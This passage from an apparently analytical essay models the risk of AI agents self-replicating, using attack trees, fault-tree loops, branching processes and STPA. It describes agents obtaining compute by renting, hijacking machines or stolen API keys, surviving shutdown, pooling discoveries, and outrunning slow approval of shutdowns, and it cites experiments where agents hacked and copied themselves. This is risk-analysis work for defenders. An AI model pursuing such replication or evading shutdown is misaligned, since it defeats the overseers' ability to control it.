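Lewis and colleagues concluded that no fault tree can be complete in a mathematical sense. In their view, a tree should be judged by whether analysts can show with reasonable assurance that its omissions contribute little to the risk. They had some evidence that the reactor study they were reviewing met this standard, because nobody had found an important new accident sequence in the three years after it, and several hundred reactor-years of operation had given overlooked problems a chance to appear. Some of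 the reviewers still had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Analysts of AI replication have no comparable operating record to check their trees against.

How much an omission matters also depends on what the tree is for. *Is my attack tree correct?* (2017) distinguishes trees that cover only some of the real attacks from trees that cover all of them but also include some that would not work. A tree with gaps is enough to find a weakness, because one real attack proves that the weakness exists. Designing countermeasures requires a tree without gaps, even if it includes some impossible attacks, because blocking every attack in it also blocks every real one.

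Software can generate an attack tree that has no gaps relative to a formal model. *Quantifying the Risk of Software Attacks Using Formal Verification* (2026) describes a method that starts from a model of a program and the actions an attacker may take, derives a logical formula, and draws it as an attack tree. If the formula is false, the modelled program can't reach the bad outcome, so the tree is exhaustive by definition for that model. But an action missing from the model can't appear in the tree. Nobody has such a model for replication, which would have to include hosting companies, payment systems and everything an agent might try on the internet.

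### A leaf for routes nobody has listed

An analyst can admit that a tree is incomplete by adding an "other route" leaf. Suppose again that an agent has a 0.1 chance of finding an unlisted source of compute. With $R$ and $M$ both denied, the original tree gives a zero chance of replication, because renting and taking over machines are its only sources of compute. The new leaf raises this to

$$0.92 \times 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.037$$

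The 0.1 is a guess, and how much the guess matters depends on how good the other defences are:

| Chance of an unlisted source | Total with nothing denied | Total with $R$ and $M$ denied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.185 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.187 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.203 | 0.037 |
| 0.3 | 0.240 | 0.110 |

Raising the guess from 0.01 to 0.3 increases the undefended total by less than a third, but it increases the defended total thirtyfold. An analyst can therefore almost ignore unlisted routes while the listed ones are undefended, but the guess accounts for the whole result once defenders have closed the listed routes.

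People are likely to underestimate the probability of unlisted routes. In experiments in *Fault trees*, a psychology paper from 1978, people were quite insensitive to what had been left out of a tree. They also judged a branch more important when it was shown as two separate branches. A tree that splits getting money into earning and stealing but puts every unknown route into one leaf may therefore make the unknown routes look less important than they are. Russo and Kolzow (1994) found in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* that when branches are removed from a tree, people don't move all of the missing probability to the "all other" branch, partly because the missing causes don't come to mind.

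The leaf is still useful if the analyst asks how high its probability would have to be to matter, instead of trying to estimate it. Suppose a company will accept up to a 5% chance of replication. With $R$ and $M$ denied, the chance of an unlisted source would have to exceed about 0.14 to break that limit. Experts may be able to judge whether 0.14 is plausible even if they can't estimate the chance themselves.

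Experiments could also provide some evidence about unlisted routes. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, some agents downloaded the weights from a public site that nobody had suggested. Researchers could close every route they know of and count how often agents still succeed. This would be more relevant than counting unexpected routes in ordinary runs, because an agent has little reason to look for a new route while a familiar one works. But a test environment contains fewer opportunities than the real internet, so the count could be too low.

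The position of the leaf also matters, because an "other source of compute" leaf doesn't cover stolen API keys, which replace both weights and compute. If that route had a 0.1 chance, the total would be $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$ even if a defender denied $O$, $P$, $R$ and $M$. Of the four original blocking sets, only $\{K\}$ would still reduce the total to zero.

### Compute that earns money that buys compute

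An agent could use a machine to earn money and use the money to rent another machine. An analyst can't draw this loop in an attack tree. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* notes that attack trees and fault trees are directed acyclic graphs, so no path through the diagram leads back to where it started. If "obtain compute" appeared beneath itself, the analyst would need to know whether the agent has compute before working that out.

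Fault-tree analysts have the same difficulty with, for example, a pump that needs electricity from a generator that needs cooling water from the pump. Porotsky (2016), in *Analytic Methods to Calculate Fault Trees with Loops*, shows that such a loop can have two valid answers. Porotsky's abstract example fits replication well. Write $C$ for having compute and $F$ for having funds:

$$C = D \vee (R \wedge F), \qquad F = G \vee (E \wedge C)$$

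Here $D$ means that the agent is running on its developer's machine, $R$ that it can rent a machine, $G$ that somebody gives it money, and $E$ that it can earn money if it has compute. Suppose the developer has shut the agent down and nobody is giving it money, but it could still rent and earn. The two formulas then reduce to $C = C$, which is true whether or not the agent has compute.

Whether the agent has compute now depends on what happened earlier. If it never ran on its developer's machine, it has none. But if it ran there long enough to earn some money and rent a server, it may now be earning enough on that server to cover the rent. The tree's leaves have the same values today in both cases.

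Porotsky proves that this ambiguity disappears if leaves never switch back from true to false. The analyst can then cut the loop by assuming that it supplies nothing at the start. But $D$ does switch back when a developer shuts the agent down. Cutting the loop would then give the answer "no compute" in both cases and miss an agent that outlived its original machine.

The other solution is to unroll the loop over time. Compute in March depends on money in February, which depends on compute in February, and so on back to the start. No node then depends on itself, but the tree becomes much larger. If an agent has to obtain compute again every month, by renting with earned money, renting with stolen money or taking over machines, a tree covering one year has 48 leaves and 531,441 combinations of routes. Jackson and colleagues consider time steps feasible, but warn that adding them greatly increases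 the number of values to estimate and the uncertainty of the result. As alternatives, they mention updating a static model often or simulating many interacting agents directly.

Even an unrolled tree records only whether the agent has compute, not how much. Suppose each rented machine costs 10 a month and earns 12, and the agent spends everything it earns on renting machines. A hundred machines then become about 890 after a year. If each machine earns 9 instead, only about 28 are left. The agent can earn money in both cases, so the leaf for earning money would be marked "possible" whether the number of machines grows or shrinks.

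### One copy is not a lasting population

A similar threshold applies to the copies themselves. The simplest model of it is a branching process, in which each member of a population independently leaves a random number of successors. Suppose each copy tries twice to start another copy before somebody shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. A copy then leaves $2p$ successors on average.

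For a copy's line of descendants to die out, each of its two attempts must either fail or produce a copy whose own line dies out. The chance of extinction $q$ therefore satisfies

$$q = (1-p+pq)^2$$

and the correct solution is the smallest one between 0 and 1.

| Chance per attempt | Average successors | Chance of at least one successor | Chance of eventual extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 64% | 100% |
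| 0.6 | 1.2 | 84% | 44% |

The first population is certain to die out, while the second has a better than even chance of growing until it runs out of machines. A laboratory test that measured only whether an agent can produce a working copy would not show this. It would give success rates of 64% for the first and 84% for the second, which both look alarming and only modestly different.

A population that is certain to die out eventually may still last long enough to meet a root goal that specifies a period. With $p = 0.4$, the descendants of one copy have about a 5% chance of lasting ten generations. With 100 independent copies at the start, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one line lasts that long. The agent's chance of achieving $K$ therefore depends on how many copies it starts with, which the replication tree doesn't record.

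*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) tests the threshold in a simulation. Each agent asks to start eight others, and a safeguard approves each request with a fixed probability. A population counts as having escaped once it reaches 100,000 agents. No populations escaped when agents averaged 0.9 successors, but 21% did when they averaged 1.1, as the branching formula predicts. The safeguard refused 89% of requests in the first case and 86% in the second. If a hosting company refused 86% of suspicious requests, each agent would still more than replace itself on average, even though that refusal rate might seem high enough to control the problem. A fixed limit on the total number of agents contained even populations that would otherwise have grown.

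A population that would die out on its own can also last indefinitely if something keeps adding to it. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, considers a company whose authorised agents occasionally produce unauthorised copies. Suppose these agents produce ten unauthorised copies in every generation, and each unauthorised copy leaves 0.8 successors on average. Every line eventually dies out, but the expected number of unauthorised copies settles at $10/(1-0.8) = 50$. If the authorised population keeps expanding, the number of unauthorised copies can grow without limit. Removing copies is then not enough, and the company also has to stop its authorised agents from producing them.

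### Copies that learn or fail together

The branching process assumes that copies succeed or fail independently. This is unlikely for copies of one model, because they have the same weaknesses and can share what they have learned with each other.

If many copies depend on one security flaw, repairing it could stop them all. The effect on extinction can be large even when the average number of successors stays at 1.2:

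| With a 0.6 chance per attempt | Extinction from one copy | Extinction from ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts are independent | 44% | 0.03% |
| Each copy's two attempts succeed or fail together | 67% | 1.7% |
| All attempts in a generation succeed or fail together | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the whole population either doubles, with probability 0.6, or disappears, with probability 0.4, in each generation. Starting with more copies doesn't help, because one bad generation removes them all. The average stays above one only because the few populations that survive become very large. Defenders would therefore benefit from finding something that all the copies depend on, and a population would benefit from using several kinds of host and methods of attack.

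Shared discoveries have the opposite effect. Suppose each copy has a 0.4 chance of succeeding per attempt, so the population is heading for extinction, but each attempt also has a 1% chance of discovering a technique that raises every copy's chance to 0.6. A population that starts with one copy has about a 5% chance of making the discovery before it dies out, compared with about 99% for a population that starts with 100. Testing a single copy would then give little idea of what 100 could do.

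Crawley and Tanaka develop this idea into a threshold for population size. In their model, a successful attempt adds $\kappa$ agents for each existing one, and a fraction $\mu$ of the agents is lost during each attempt. Agents that work independently grow in number only if their chance of success exceeds $\mu/\kappa$, however many there are. Agents that share their discoveries have a lower chance of failure, $f$, as their number $N$ rises:

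$$f = f_0 \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here $f_0$ is the chance of failure measured with $N_0$ agents, and $\beta$ describes how much they gain from working together. In one example, 16 agents have a 10% chance of success, but the population needs a 20% chance to grow. With $\beta = 0.035$, doubling the number of agents reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4%. The population still shrinks if it has fewer than about 463 agents and grows if it has more, even though no individual agent has become more capable.

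The figure of 463 is an illustration rather than a forecast, and it is very sensitive to $\beta$. Doubling $\beta$ lowers the threshold to about 86, and halving it raises the threshold to about 13,400. Crawley and Tanaka also assume that machines don't run short and that larger populations are no easier to detect. If defenders notice large populations sooner, losses would rise with size, and the threshold could be higher or not exist at all. Few data are available to settle this. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents.

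Different kinds of agent can also help each other. Cadotte proves that two populations can grow when they interact even if each would decline alone. For example, one kind of agent might be good at finding vulnerable machines and the other at earning money. A defender who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that both were under control.

The timing of good and bad periods matters too, even if their overall frequency stays the same. Suppose a population either doubles or halves in each generation, with equal probability. If whichever happens first continues for four generations, the population has a 50% chance of growing sixteenfold, but if good and bad generations alternate, it returns to its original size. Cadotte gives a more general version of this result. A single probability for $K$ can't represent this difference unless the analyst has worked out the population's behaviour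 separately and entered the result in the leaf.

### The objection from systems safety

Carlucci and colleagues raise a broader objection to fault trees, event trees and bowtie diagrams. These methods trace an accident back to the failure of individual parts, so they can miss dangers that arise when the parts all work as intended but interact badly. They also assume a clear triggering event. Loss of control over AI may have no such event if people gradually hand over more decisions and check fewer of them.

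One method they use instead is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst lists the outcomes to avoid, then draws a control structure, which shows who can give commands to whom and what information comes back. For each command, the analyst asks how it could be unsafe, for instance because somebody gives it at the wrong time or not at all. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons this might happen.

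Carlucci and colleagues apply STPA to a company that uses an AI agent to write code. One unsafe possibility is that the company's safety team shuts down an instance of the agent only after it has caused harm. This could happen because the warning reached the team late, or because the team recognised the danger at once but had to wait for approval. In the second case, nobody has made a mistake and no equipment has broken, but the approval procedure is slower than the agent.

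Delays in approving a shutdown affect $K$. Suppose that a copy makes one attempt an hour to start another and succeeds 10% of the time. If defenders shut each copy down after 8 hours, each leaves 0.8 successors on average and the population dies out. If they have to wait another 4 hours for approval, each copy leaves 1.2 and the population can grow. Real delays may be far longer. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* estimates that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion.

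STPA also has gaps. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They attach no likelihoods to their findings and describe the reasons they identified as candidates, not a complete list. Their analysis also stops at the boundary of the developer's organisation, whereas a replicating population would run mostly outside it. They also use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks for ordinary variations in work that combine to cause harm. FRAM assumes that nobody is deliberately working around the controls, so it is a poor fit for an agent trying to evade shutdown.

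The objection is also weaker against attack trees than against fault trees, because attack steps can succeed when nothing has failed. *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees* (2019) notes that these steps are actions rather than component failures. For example, the replication tree includes the route in which an agent earns money honestly and rents a server, even though the agent uses the payment system and the hosting company as their owners intended.

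Replication also has a clearer starting point than loss of control in general. Investigators can check whether a copy is running on a particular machine and whether it answers requests, but they would find it much harder to say when a company stopped understanding its own software.

This reply works better for some leaves than for others. *An ontological lens on attack trees* notes that researchers disagree about whether leaves represent actions or subgoals. Renting a machine ($R$) is an action, but surviving shutdowns ($K$) is a subgoal that depends on what the agent, the hosting companies and the safety teams do, and how quickly. Dividing $K$ into smaller leaves would help list the ways shutdown can fail, but would not show how a slow approval procedure, an overloaded safety team and a growing population make each other worse.

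A population can also become self-sustaining gradually. Suppose a company lets an agent add servers when demand rises, pays the bills automatically and, over a year, stops reviewing them. The company authorised every copy, and investigators could find out when each one started. But they might not find a particular moment when the agent took over maintaining the population from the company.
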